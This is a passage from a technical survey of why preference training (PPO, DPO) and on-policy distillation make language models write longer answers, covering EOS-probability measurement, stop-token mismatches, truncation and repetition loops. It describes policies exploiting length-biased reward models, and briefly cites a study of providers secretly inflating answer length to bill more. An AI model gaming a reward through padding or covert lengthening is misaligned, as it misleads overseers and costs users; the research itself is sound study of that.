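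Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length and is highest at a chosen target length. The next table gives the average response length and the share of comparisons won against the starting model, with language models simulating human judges.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
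| PPO, length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The length-only reward matched the learned one almost exactly, which is a poor result for the learned reward. The result also counts against the simplest account, in which training only lowers the probability of stopping. On WebGPT and RLCD, answers from length-only training won more often than the starting model's longest answers, despite being shorter. Singhal and colleagues infer that the training changed the quality of the text as well as its length. They suggest that the KL penalty contributes to this because it penalizes repetitive padding, so the model lengthens its answers with more descriptive text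 instead.

Most of the remedies they tried changed PPO itself. Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120 but barely affected answers on Stack (250) or RLCD (97). Rescaling the rewards gave answers of 128, 249 and 82 tokens, respectively. Subtracting a length penalty worked only on RLCD, and discarding long outputs worked only on WebGPT. On the other datasets, the reward failed to rise during training with these two methods. Answers stayed longer than the starting model's in every successful run, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO.

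PPO evidently need not lengthen answers when the reward model does not favor longer ones. The longer response was preferred in only 56 to 63 percent of pairs in the preference data, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that preferred responses were longer as often as they were shorter. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the starting model's 203. These answers beat standard PPO's in 57 percent of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62), and answers still grew to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance. Training with a separate harmlessness reward model, whose scores correlated negatively with length, did not lengthen answers.

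Length doesn't always fully explain the improvement from PPO. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and found that PPO's summaries beat the starting model's at every relative length. Their cap of 53 tokens left little room for the summaries to get longer.

Singhal and colleagues measured lengths and rewards but not stop probabilities, so their results do not show whether the model stops later in the same answer or writes a different one. Their sample answers include examples of both. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory, and the PPO model opened with nearly the same sentence and continued for several more. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper and plastic cups, while the PPO model chose iron and aluminium nails, explained why, and went through the other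 options.

Training on WebGPT cut responses off at 156 tokens, but evaluation allowed 256, and answers then averaged 230. The model therefore usually kept writing past the longest responses the reward model had scored during training. A general fall in the stop probability would carry over to these later positions, but a habit of adding more points might too. On Stack, answers averaged 257 tokens against a cap of 256, so almost none can have ended with EOS.

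Training lasted 150 to 200 steps, and these runs were probably far from the optimum that the formula describes. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.70 while answers grew by 130 tokens, a gain of about 0.1 for each added 20-token sentence. With the KL penalty used there, a tenth of that gain per sentence would keep the invented model writing forever.

### How PPO handles EOS

PPO approaches the optimum in small steps that vary greatly in size. When the stop probability after a text is $h$, the average update to the EOS logit is proportional to $h(1-h)$ times the difference in expected reward between stopping and continuing. At a sentence end with $h = 0.2$, $h(1-h)$ is 0.16. In mid-sentence, with $h = 0.0001$, it is 1,600 times smaller. Training therefore changes the EOS logit mostly where the model already stops some of the time.

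For an end-of-sequence logit bias shared by all positions, the average policy gradient is minus the covariance between a response's reward and $H$, the sum of its stop probabilities. Since $H$ tends to be larger for longer responses, a reward that rises with length lowers the bias and makes stopping less likely. If reward and $H$ are uncorrelated, the average gradient is zero, however long the responses are. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes the compatible point that longer responses produce larger gradients, but that this does not by itself encourage length.

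Several choices in the code also affect stopping. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's early work on summaries and documented more than 20 implementation details. The reward model outputs a score at every token, but it is trained only on the score at EOS, and the others are almost always negative. In one summary, most of the scores shown were between −7.0 and −1.8, and the score at EOS was 0.65. A response that reaches the length limit without EOS has no valid score, so the code assigns it −1. This is called the "EOS trick".

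Huang and colleagues write that the trick also encourages concise answers. That is true near the cap, where a response that fails to stop loses its whole score. Far from the cap it has little effect, because the model can still stop in time. A flat −1 can even favor not stopping. A larger reward model gave scores of −3.4 and −4.0 to two properly finished summaries from their 1-billion-parameter starting model, and responses that bad would score higher by running into the cap.

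The *PPO Trainer* documentation for a widely used Hugging Face library recommends subtracting a constant from the truncated response's score instead, so that a bad response doesn't score higher for not finishing. Recipes differ widely in the size of the penalty. *REBEL* (2024) gives over-long summaries a fixed −1, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses about −10. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tried penalties from 5 to 40 and settled on 10, but still reports an implicit bias toward longer responses. DAPO, a newer recipe described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, drops truncated responses from the loss to avoid punishing good tokens that came before the cut, but the model then learns nothing from its failures to stop. A gentler variant increases the penalty as the response nears the cap.

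PPO also trains a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Tokens that lead to better results than the value model predicted become more probable. Developers commonly initialise the value model from the reward model, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can shorten responses. The reward model scores unfinished text too low, so early tokens look better than they are and the model learns to favour them over later ones. On competition mathematics, where a rule checks the answer and does not obviously favour any length, output length collapsed soon after training began. If the same bias operates in RLHF on preferences, responses there grow longer despite it.

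Response length can also depend on where the code gives the reward. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used no human preferences; their reward was the log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained base. Responses grew without limit when they gave this reward token by token, but the growth stopped when they gave the whole sum at EOS. They attribute the growth to the model extending its responses to collect more reward. But the token rewards add up to the same total as the single reward at EOS, so both versions have the same optimum, and the difference must come from how PPO assigns credit. With their settings, a reward's influence on earlier tokens shrinks by 5 percent per token, apart from what the value model passes back. A reward at EOS therefore has only about 8 percent of its influence 50 tokens earlier, while a token-level reward affects the decision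 to continue almost at once. The algorithm can thus cause runaway length even when the objective does not favor it.

### Measurements since 2025

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that answers still grow under RLHF. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a value model, doubled the length of its answers to a set of difficult prompts from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper's own method, which rescales rewards by relative length, kept them at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary for that gain.

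Measurements of how RLHF on preferences changes the probability of stopping after a fixed text are hard to find. Hugging Face's trainer logs the number of EOS tokens generated, which shows how many responses finish but not whether the model has become less likely to stop after the same words. The closest measurements come from distillation, in which a student model learns from another model's token probabilities. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) reports that the student's probability of stopping collapsed. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that response length grew uncontrollably under a loose format rule, and adopted a rule that required EOS after the final tag.

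Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable, gives indirect evidence about the probability of stopping. Rafailov and colleagues found that responses became far longer when they searched a DPO model with more than five candidates, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that they saw the same with PPO. Every added token lowers a text's total probability, so a search with no length adjustment should favor short answers. The long responses suggest that, in some stretches of text, these models always give some continuation a far higher probability than stopping.

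*Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) tested whether the EOS token alone explains over-long answers in finished assistants, but did not track changes over the course of RLHF. Training on the start of an answer plus its true EOS token helped, but training on the start plus the closing stretch of text helped more. The paper calls a single-token account "too narrow" and attributes the excess length to both the model's content budget and its tendency to keep going.

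## Measuring the stop probability before and after training

Researchers can measure EOS suppression by running the reference model and the tuned model over the same text and comparing their stop probabilities at each position. Few published studies have done this. Two that did, both on DPO, found that EOS had become less probable at the ends of fixed responses.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with a set of prompts and one fixed response to each, then runs the models from before and after training on this text without generating anything new. For each prompt and response, a single pass through the network gives the model's next-token probabilities at every position, including the one right after the last word.

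The stop probability at each position is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that end a response. According to *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, the chat versions of Llama 3.1 declare three such tokens, and those of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 declare two. A researcher who tracks only one of them could mistake a shift in probability from that token to another end token for a fall in the stop probability.

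The models can be compared first at the reference end, where the fixed response finished, and then at earlier sentence ends, where it could have stopped but didn't. If training acted like a constant EOS bias, the shift between the models would be about the same at all of these points. If training instead raised the length at which the model tends to stop, the shift may be small after the first sentence and large at the reference end.

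The fixed text stops at the reference end, so the researcher has to extend it, for example by blocking the stop tokens and letting the reference model generate a few more sentences. The researcher then measures both models' stop probabilities on this continuation. If the tuned model's stop probability recovers at the next sentence end, training has delayed the stop by about a sentence. If it stays low, responses can run much longer.

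Log-odds are the best unit for the comparison:

$$\delta = \log\frac{h}{1-h} - \log\frac{h_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-h_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

An EOS bias of $b$ shifts the log-odds of stopping by $\delta = b$ at every position, however likely the stop was. For example, a fall in the stop probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and a fall from 0.01 to 0.0045 both reduce the odds of stopping by about 56 percent. For greedy decoding, the researcher should also record the EOS margin.

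The choice of fixed responses can bias the result. Suppose that at half of all sentence ends the reference model stops with probability 0.3 and the tuned model with probability 0.1, and that at the other half the numbers are reversed. Averaged over all sentence ends, the two models are equally likely to stop. But three quarters of the reference model's responses end at points where its own stop probability is 0.3. Across the final sentence ends of all its responses, the reference model's stop probability averages 0.25 and the tuned model's averages 0.15, which looks like suppression. The same comparison on the tuned model's responses would show the opposite. Using responses written by a third party avoids this bias, as does measuring at every sentence end.

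### Averages that mislead

Recording stop probabilities while each model writes its own responses is easier, but it is almost no help in explaining why length changed. The stop probabilities along a sampled response add up to 1 on average, so their average over all the tokens a model writes is 1 divided by its average response length.

In the invented model with 20-token sentences, halving the odds of stopping lengthens the average response from 100 tokens to 180, so the average stop probability per token falls from 1/100 to 1/180. A model that always wrote exactly nine sentences would have the same average, even though it always stops as soon as its response is complete.

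*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) studies how a company selling access to a language model could secretly lengthen answers to charge more, using five techniques that range from hidden instructions to extra training. The paper averages the stop probability over every position of each answer, finds that it falls sharply under all five techniques, and concludes that they share a mechanism, delayed termination. But this average also depends on answer length, and the techniques made answers 10 to 720 times as long. With greedy decoding, an answer that ends in one confident stop has an average close to 1 divided by its length, so the average would have fallen even if the model had ended every answer as confidently as before. A hidden instruction to write more could lower it just by adding content.

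Running both models over the same text solves that problem, but an average over all positions can still mislead, because a response has few places where it is likely to end. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, drew 200 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 300 prompts. If the stop probability were the same at every token, the standard deviation of length for a prompt would be about as large as the mean, but they measured about 15 percent of the mean. They explain this by treating a response as a series of segments, such as sentences or list items, with a decision about whether to continue after each. Across six models, they estimate that a long answer contains the equivalent of 25 to 90 independent opportunities to stop, which is few for answers that often run to many hundreds of tokens. They inferred this from the spread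 of lengths and did not read the EOS probabilities themselves.

Suppose a 300-token response has 15 sentence ends. Training lowers the log-odds of stopping by 1.5 at each of them and raises the log-odds by 0.1 at the other 285 positions, where stopping is so improbable that the rise makes no difference. The average shift is +0.02, which makes stopping look slightly more likely even though its odds have fallen by 78 percent at every point where the response might have ended. Averaging plain probabilities would usually get the direction right but make the change look negligible. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 at the reference end would lower the average over 300 positions by only 0.0013.

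Fine-tuning often leaves most token choices unchanged. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a method for counting the ones that change. The method generates text greedily with the trained model, then checks how highly the base model ranks each token. A position is unshifted if the base model ranks the token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied this method to models trained on mathematics and reasoning. After one of the two kinds of training it compares, 78.9 percent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 percent were shifted.

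But ranks are a poor guide to stopping, so a researcher interested in stopping has to measure the stop probability itself. If the base model ranks EOS first and "However" second after a sentence, and the trained model continues with "However", the method would count this position as marginal, even though continuing there may have doubled the length of the response.

### EOS after training on UltraFeedback

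Liu, Liu and Cohan measured the change in EOS probability as part of a study of how closely DPO should hold a model to its reference. They used DPO to train a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, with β from 0.1 down to 0.005. They then ran the tuned models and the reference model over responses from the dataset's validation set and averaged the log-ratio $\log(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each token in the vocabulary over all its occurrences.

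EOS occurs only where a response finishes, so its average log-ratio measures the change in stop probability at the reference end. Other models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, so the ends are not biased toward the reference model in the way described above.

Training drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the probability of EOS fell the most, and it fell further at smaller values of β. To show how large some of the changes were, Liu and colleagues note that an average log-ratio of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less probable.

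Such averages can exaggerate the typical change. If the log-probability of EOS stayed the same at nine response ends out of ten and fell by 20 at the tenth, the average change would be −2, the same as if the probability had fallen about sevenfold at every response end. The comparison also leaves out the ends of earlier sentences, because it measures EOS only where the text contains it. It therefore can't distinguish a general fall in the probability of stopping from a fall only at the ends of complete answers.

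As expected, average length grew, from 205 to 359 with β at 0.01, the value that gave the best benchmark score. Responses were generally longer at smaller values of β. This pattern alone does not show that more suppression produces more length, because a smaller β weakens the constraint on every token and so also lets the content of the answers change more.

Liu and colleagues also compared the probability of EOS at the ends of chosen and rejected responses. DPO pushes the EOS logit in opposite directions at these two places, so a model that learned the distinction would give EOS quite different probabilities in each, while a model that had only become less likely to stop in general would give it a low probability in both.

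They compared DPO with their reference-free objective, whose responses were about twice as long. DPO left a larger gap between chosen and rejected endings, while the reference-free objective gave EOS more extreme probabilities overall. They conclude that the reference model helps stabilise the tuned model's behaviour. The result also suggests that the reference-free objective comes closer to suppressing EOS in general, while DPO's effect depends more on the text.

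The comparison averages over different values of β, which may hide large differences between individual models. Part of the gap may also have existed before preference training, because a better response is more likely to end at a natural stopping point.

### EOS after training on short dialogues

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, found a similar fall in models trained to play the therapist in Chinese-language exercises for autistic children. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, which here means affirming a child's wrong answer or following a change of subject. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on therapy dialogues and then trained it on 912 preference pairs, in which the two responses usually differed by a few edits. Chosen responses averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8.

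The paper introducing TD-DPO measured stopping by giving each model a dialogue followed by a reference response and recording the probability of EOS at the end of the response. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than in the supervised model. It was also lower after OTPO, a DPO variant that gives more weight to tokens with similar meanings in the preferred and rejected responses. After TD-DPO, it was close to the supervised model's.

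The next table shows what the models wrote for the 182 test dialogues, with GPT-4.1 judging sycophancy.

| Training | Average tokens | Responses of 30 tokens or more | Four-token repetition | Not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 9.5 | 2.2% | 0.98% | 58% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.13% | 87% |
| OTPO | 16.0 | 9.9% | 1.93% | 90% |
| SimPO | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.36% | 77% |
| TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.5% | 0.33% | 92% |

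Most of DPO's growth may have come from a few runaway responses. The percentages for DPO correspond to 19 responses of at least 30 tokens after training, up from 4 before. If those 15 additional responses accounted for the whole rise in the average, each would have grown by about 100 tokens, and the typical response would not have grown. In one published example, a child says excavators have wings. The DPO model corrects the mistake and then repeatedly asks what type of machine it is.

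The length imbalance in the training pairs does not explain much of this growth either. When Lai and colleagues let GPT-4.1 write the pairs without keeping the edits small, chosen responses were 50 percent longer than rejected ones, up from 27 percent, but DPO's average output rose only from 17.8 to 19.2 tokens.

The measurement may be biased because the supervised model wrote some of the benchmark's responses. The procedure kept the model's output as the chosen response whenever it was not sycophantic, and an expert then checked the test set. Some of the reference ends are therefore places where this model ended its own response, so almost any further training would look like suppression. TD-DPO provides a control because it used the same training pairs and changed the model's behaviour on the main task at least as much, yet the EOS probability barely changed. The bias alone is therefore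 unlikely to explain the fall under DPO.

### The curve past the reference end

Lai and colleagues also let each model continue greedily for 16 steps past the end of the reference response and recorded its EOS probability at every step. DPO's median stayed below the supervised model's throughout, while TD-DPO's curve was much closer to the supervised model's.

They then counted the cases in which the EOS probability had not risen above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the curves for TD-DPO and the supervised model nearly coincided, while DPO had more cases below the threshold. At 0.5, TD-DPO had slightly more such cases than the supervised model but clearly fewer than DPO. Some of the DPO model's responses evidently still lacked a high probability of stopping after several more words, which fits the repetition in its output.

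Only the first point on these curves compares the models on the same text. After that, each model is conditioned on its own continuation, so a low EOS probability may mean that the model is halfway through generating another question. Lai and colleagues also do not explain how they handled cases where EOS was the greedy choice. This matters most for the supervised model, which would often have stopped immediately. Running all the models over one shared continuation would remove both problems.

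### What TD-DPO and SimPO add

TD-DPO finds the text that the chosen and rejected responses share. In the rejected response, it halves the loss weight of the shared tokens and doubles the weight of the edited ones, while the chosen response keeps its normal weights. Lai and colleagues argue that DPO degrades a model by disturbing tokens that have nothing to do with the preference. On shared tokens, the DPO model had indeed moved further from the supervised model than the TD-DPO model had, while on edited tokens the two had moved about equally far.

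The weighting may also affect EOS directly. Both responses end with EOS, so it would count as a shared token if the comparison includes it. Training would then raise the EOS logit at the end of the chosen response by the usual amount, but lower it at the end of the rejected response by only half that much. This would favour stopping even if the drift on other tokens did no harm.

An ablation partly fits this account. When Lai and colleagues moved the same weights to the chosen response, outputs averaged 17.2 tokens. The average was 11.0 with the weights on both responses and 7.8 with the weights on the rejected response alone. One would expect this order from the pushes on EOS. But plain DPO, like the version with weights on both responses, treats the two EOS tokens equally, and its outputs averaged 17.8 tokens, so the other shared tokens must matter as well. A version that ignored all shared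 tokens in both responses averaged 9.3 tokens, close to the supervised model's 9.5.

SimPO, another alternative to DPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. It shortened outputs to 7.9 tokens on the same pairs, so training on longer chosen responses does not always lengthen a model's answers. Liu and colleagues tested a reference-free objective that summed the log-probabilities instead, and it made answers much longer. The lack of a reference model is therefore not enough to explain that growth, although the two experiments used different models and data. Lai and colleagues do not discuss EOS under SimPO, so it is unclear whether stopping became more probable or the content became shorter. They also gave every method the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

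### Why the fall does not show cause

Together, the two studies make it fairly clear that DPO can lower the EOS probability at the end of a fixed response. They used models from different families, and one trained on tens of thousands of general-purpose pairs while the other trained on 912 very short ones. Responses also became longer in both. Neither study reports the EOS probability at earlier sentence ends, and neither changed the EOS probability without also changing the rest of the model.

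A lower EOS probability could result from a longer plan, and running both models over fixed text does not rule this out. In the therapy dialogues, a model that had learned to add a hint after correcting the child would give EOS a low probability at the end of a response that had no hint.

Training could also cause repetition and lower the EOS probability separately. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* links training against rejected responses to more repetition and to a lower probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. If so, DPO may start a loop by making a repeated phrase more likely, and also lower the EOS probability at the point where the reference response ends. Restoring the EOS probability might then shorten the loop without removing its cause.

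The size of the fall in the stop probability also matters. Shi and colleagues found that the stop probability rises over hundreds of tokens as a response goes on, whereas in the invented model it is the same after every sentence. Suppose the log-odds of stopping rise by 0.8 for every 100 tokens, which would roughly reproduce the spread of lengths they measured for Qwen3-32B. Halving the odds at every point would then delay the stop by about 87 tokens, because the log-odds take that long to regain the 0.693 lost by halving. For an average response of 908 tokens, this is an increase of about 10 percent, compared with 80 percent in the invented model. A real fall in the EOS probability can therefore contribute to longer responses and still be much too small to explain most of the growth. To find out how much it explains, researchers have to change the EOS logit on its own, as experiments with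 an EOS bias do.

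## Ruling out stop-token mismatch and other faults

Mistakes in the code around a model can also make it stop late. Some leave the probability of EOS unchanged, while others lower it for reasons unrelated to preferences. Most take minutes to check for, so researchers should rule them out before attributing a fall in the probability of EOS to DPO or RLHF.

### Stop tokens missing from the decoder's list

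Base models learn to close a document with an end-of-document token. Chat training usually adds an end-of-turn token, which closes a single message. Several of a model's configuration files specify an EOS token, but Forgather's documentation page *eos and generate stopping* explains that only the EOS tokens listed in the generation configuration end a response in Hugging Face's generation code.

If the decoder's list of stop tokens lacks the token a model has learned to end with, the model produces that token at the right moment but decoding continues. The response is too long, even though the stop probability, summed over all stop tokens, has not fallen. Printing the raw output with special tokens visible exposes the fault, because a stop token appears in the middle of the text.

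The risk is greatest when developers train a base model on chat-formatted data. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's fine-tuning and preference training library, warns that users of Qwen base models must match the EOS token to the chat format. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a report on training Qwen to write code, found that mixing the two end markers produced responses that never ended or broke off mid-function.

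### Distillation between models with different stop tokens

A mismatch does more damage when it enters the training signal. Yang, Yu and colleagues studied this in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, using on-policy distillation. This is not preference training, since it involves neither comparisons between responses nor a reward model. A student model writes responses, and a stronger teacher model supplies a score for each token the student chose:

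$$A_t = \log p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Training makes a token more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which ends its responses with the end-of-document token. The teacher was the chat model Qwen3-4B, which is more likely to end with the end-of-turn token. Over 200 training steps on mathematics problems, the student's responses grew until many hit the 7,168-token cap. In one test response, the student reached the correct answer after 1,094 tokens, then repeated its final-answer block 704 times.

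Suppose the student has finished an answer and gives the end-of-document token a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives that token 0.0001 and the end-of-turn token 0.95. Both models would very probably stop here, yet the student's stop token gets a score of log(0.0001/0.8), or −9.0. Training therefore lowers that token's probability, which fell from about 0.8 to near zero in the experiment.

The student cannot learn the replacement either, because the teacher scores only tokens that the student samples, and the student gave the end-of-turn token a probability of about $10^{-11}$. Even if each of the run's 12,800 responses had a hundred chances to stop, the odds of the student sampling that token at least once would be about 1 in 80,000.

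Yang, Yu and colleagues first tried adding the end-of-turn token to the decoder's stop list. This barely changed response length over the course of training, because the student almost never produced the added token and training still penalised the one it did produce. They then treated all stop tokens as one action, summing their probabilities in each model before computing the score. In the invented example, the score becomes log(0.9501/0.8), or +0.17, so training now encourages the student to stop. Summing the probabilities brought response length much closer to the teacher's. Two variants that moved all the teacher's stopping probability onto the student's own stop token worked about as well.

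Other groups had already encountered this problem. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) maps both models' EOS tokens to one shared event before comparing them. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead masks troublesome special tokens, which raised the student's average mathematics score from 36.4 to 40.7.

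### How far the result isolates EOS

The fall in stop probability from 0.8 to near zero probably overstates the suppression. Yang, Yu and colleagues measured this probability at the last position of each response the student wrote, including responses cut off by the length cap. As training went on, more of these positions were in the middle of a loop, where a low stop probability is normal. The evidence from changing the training signal is stronger.

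In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a useful control with the same student and a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. In one version, they mapped the student's stop token to the teacher's. In another, they left the mismatch in place but removed the training signal wherever the student had sampled a stop token.

| Treatment of the stop token | Training responses that hit the cap | Average length in validation |
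|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 7,234 tokens |
| Mapped to the teacher's token | 25% | 3,939 tokens |
| No training signal | 25% | 3,761 tokens |

The last version never rewards the student for stopping, so the penalty on its stop token must have caused most of the growth. Something else may have caused the rest. In a related run with the same two models, 14 percent of responses hit the cap at the start of training.

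In that related run, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the failure comes from scoring only one sampled token at a time. They compared the models over 16 tokens at each position, and average length still rose from about 1,200 tokens to 4,100. The update to each token is still scaled by the student's own probability of producing it, so a probability of $10^{-11}$ hardly changes.

A penalty on EOS can also affect other tokens, because they share the same weights. In a sample of 200 positions from a run with another teacher, the single stop token accounted for 32 percent of the influence that positions had on one another's updates. Late stopping might therefore be a side effect of a large, disruptive update. Zhang and colleagues found evidence against this when they aligned the stop tokens and then heavily penalised one ordinary token at a time, such as "The" or a paragraph break. The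 student switched from the penalised token to others, with slightly lower accuracy, whereas it had no usable replacement for its stop token.

Suppressing EOS can therefore lengthen responses a great deal without any preference for longer ones. This doesn't show that DPO or RLHF lengthens them in the same way.

### Other model families and a second collapse

Yang, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more model families. In each case the student was a base model, and the teacher was a later version from the same family.

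| Student | Same declared stop list as teacher? | Stopping under plain distillation | Stopping with one shared stop action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | Falls to near zero | Recovers quickly |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | Falls to near zero | Recovers late; responses stay well above the teacher's length |
| Gemma-3-4B | Yes | Falls to near zero | Recovers late; length approaches the teacher's |
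| K2-Horizon-7B | Yes | Moves to the teacher's token, then collapses | Collapses late, more gradually |

Comparing stop lists is not enough to rule out a mismatch. The base and chat versions of Gemma have the same two stop tokens, but the base model assigns more probability to one and the chat model to the other. A researcher therefore has to record the probability of each stop token as well as their sum.

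K2-Horizon's developers released checkpoints from several stages of its training, so students started from different stages could be compared. The pretrained checkpoint already sampled the teacher's preferred stop token sometimes, so plain distillation could teach the student to use it. Response length rose, levelled off and then rose again, until almost every response hit the cap and the probabilities of both stop tokens approached zero. The same late growth occurred when training treated the two tokens as one action, so a stop-token mismatch cannot explain it. Students started from later checkpoints, which already favoured the teacher's token, did not show this late growth, but their runs lasted 200 steps rather than 400.

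The cause of the late collapse is unknown, but Yang, Yu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the earlier growth that remained after the fix. Each token's score leaves out what the student will write next. Let $p$ be the student's stop probability at some point and $C$ the expected divergence from the teacher over the rest of the response, counted as zero if the student stops. Training on the divergence of whole responses would push the stopping logit up by $pC$ more than the token-by-token score does. Since $C$ is never negative, the token-by-token score is biased towards continuing by comparison.

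### A switch of stop token that looks like suppression

In preference training, the reference and tuned models normally start with the same stop token, but the tuned model can switch to a different one if the preference data end responses with it. Suppose that, at the end of an answer, training lowers the probability of the end-of-document token from 0.80 to 0.05 and raises the probability of the end-of-turn token from 0.02 to 0.80. A researcher who tracked only the end-of-document token would report a sixteenfold fall, although the combined probability of stopping had risen from 0.82 to 0.85.

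Stop-token mismatch is unlikely to explain the fall that Liu, Liu and Cohan measured after DPO, because they used Mistral-7B, which Forgather lists with a single stop token. It is a more plausible explanation for the therapy-dialogue study by Lai and colleagues, since Qwen2.5's chat models have two stop tokens. But switching between recognised stop tokens would not have made responses longer, and they did get longer in that study.

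### EOS missing from the training loss

Training software processes examples in batches and fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. The loss should ignore padding, and common code does this by masking every position that holds the padding token. When developers reuse EOS for padding, as many do, the mask also removes the real EOS at the end of each response from the loss. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often fails to stop writing, and that this could worsen the growth in length under RLHF. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids the practice for the same reason, and Hugging Face advises using different tokens for padding and EOS.

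If the fault occurs in supervised fine-tuning, the reference model is bad at stopping even before preference training. In DPO, the same mask would remove the EOS terms from both responses, as Meta's engineers did deliberately for Llama 3, and could lower the probability of EOS further. To find the fault, a researcher can take one training batch, list the tokens that count toward the loss, and check that they include the stop token at the end of each response.

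Truncation can remove the EOS token even if the mask is correct. In the GitHub thread *eos token is truncated when max_length is shorter than the total input*, a user fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found that examples over the length limit lost their end token. A reply recommended dropping whole messages instead of truncating them. *CodeForge-MA* truncates from the left, which removes part of the prompt but keeps the response and its ending.

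In preference training, truncation affects the two responses unequally, because the longer one loses its ending first. In the earlier worked pair, a limit of four tokens would leave "a b EOS" intact but cut the EOS from "a b c d EOS". This would remove the push to stop after "a b c d", and the total push on a shared bias would go from −0.6 to −1.1. Training on a dataset whose chosen responses are usually longer would then suppress EOS more than the length imbalance alone would. The problem can be detected by measuring what share of chosen and rejected responses still end in a stop token after preprocessing, which should be close to 100 percent for both.

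Reinforcement learning has its own version of this fault, since a response cut off at the generation limit contains no EOS to learn from. Early in one mathematics model's training, about 40 percent of responses hit the 8,000-token limit (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025). The model's developers tried leaving these responses out of the update but got better results by penalising them, as PPO recipes do when EOS is missing.

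### Repetition loops

A model caught in a loop will usually run to the length cap, even if it stops normally elsewhere. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows why with a text that repeats one sentence about a cemetery. With each repetition, the model's probabilities for the next words of the sentence rose, soon approaching 1 and leaving little probability for EOS.

Developers often respond with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used, but the penalty can also keep responses from ending. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases. Raising it to 1.30 on one model made 22 of 30 responses to a programming prompt hit the length limit, with increasingly broken syntax. The reference and tuned models therefore need identical decoding settings.

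Loops are easy to detect because repeated text compresses well. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) flagged a response if its last 10,000 characters compressed more than tenfold. In three student–teacher pairs, the flagged share jumped from near zero to between 0.3 and 0.6 within about 30 steps of distillation, while nearly all responses began to hit the length cap. Most chat answers are too short for that window, so counting repeated four-token sequences, as Lai and colleagues did after DPO, suits them better. Comparing median lengths also helps, since a few runaway responses can raise the average a lot.

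Researchers disagree about whether loops cause late stopping or follow from it. Luo and colleagues attribute the growth to the distillation signal, which gave repeated tokens scores about four to nine times as high as others after the collapse. Yang, Yu and colleagues reply that the student must first fail to stop, though they accept that Luo's models did not have the same mismatch in declared stop lists. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher rarely looped when answering a problem from the start, but looped more often when continuing a student's text from near or after the first repetition. So even a good teacher may reinforce the loop once a student has run past its answer.

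If a loop starts after a complete answer, the model probably failed to stop when it should have. That cause is unlikely if the loop starts halfway through an argument.

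## Separating later stopping from different content

Even after a researcher rules out mismatched stop tokens and other faults, a lower stop probability on fixed text is consistent with both explanations for longer answers, later stopping and different content. A more decisive test is to build a hybrid of the two models that takes the decision to stop from one and every other token from the other.

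### Swapping the stop probability between models

At each step, both models read the same text $x$. Call the model that supplies the stopping A and the model that supplies the content B. The hybrid stops with A's stop probability, $h_A(x)$, and gives any token $v$ that does not end the response the probability

$$p(v \mid x) = \big(1-h_A(x)\big)\,\frac{p_B(v \mid x)}{1-h_B(x)}$$

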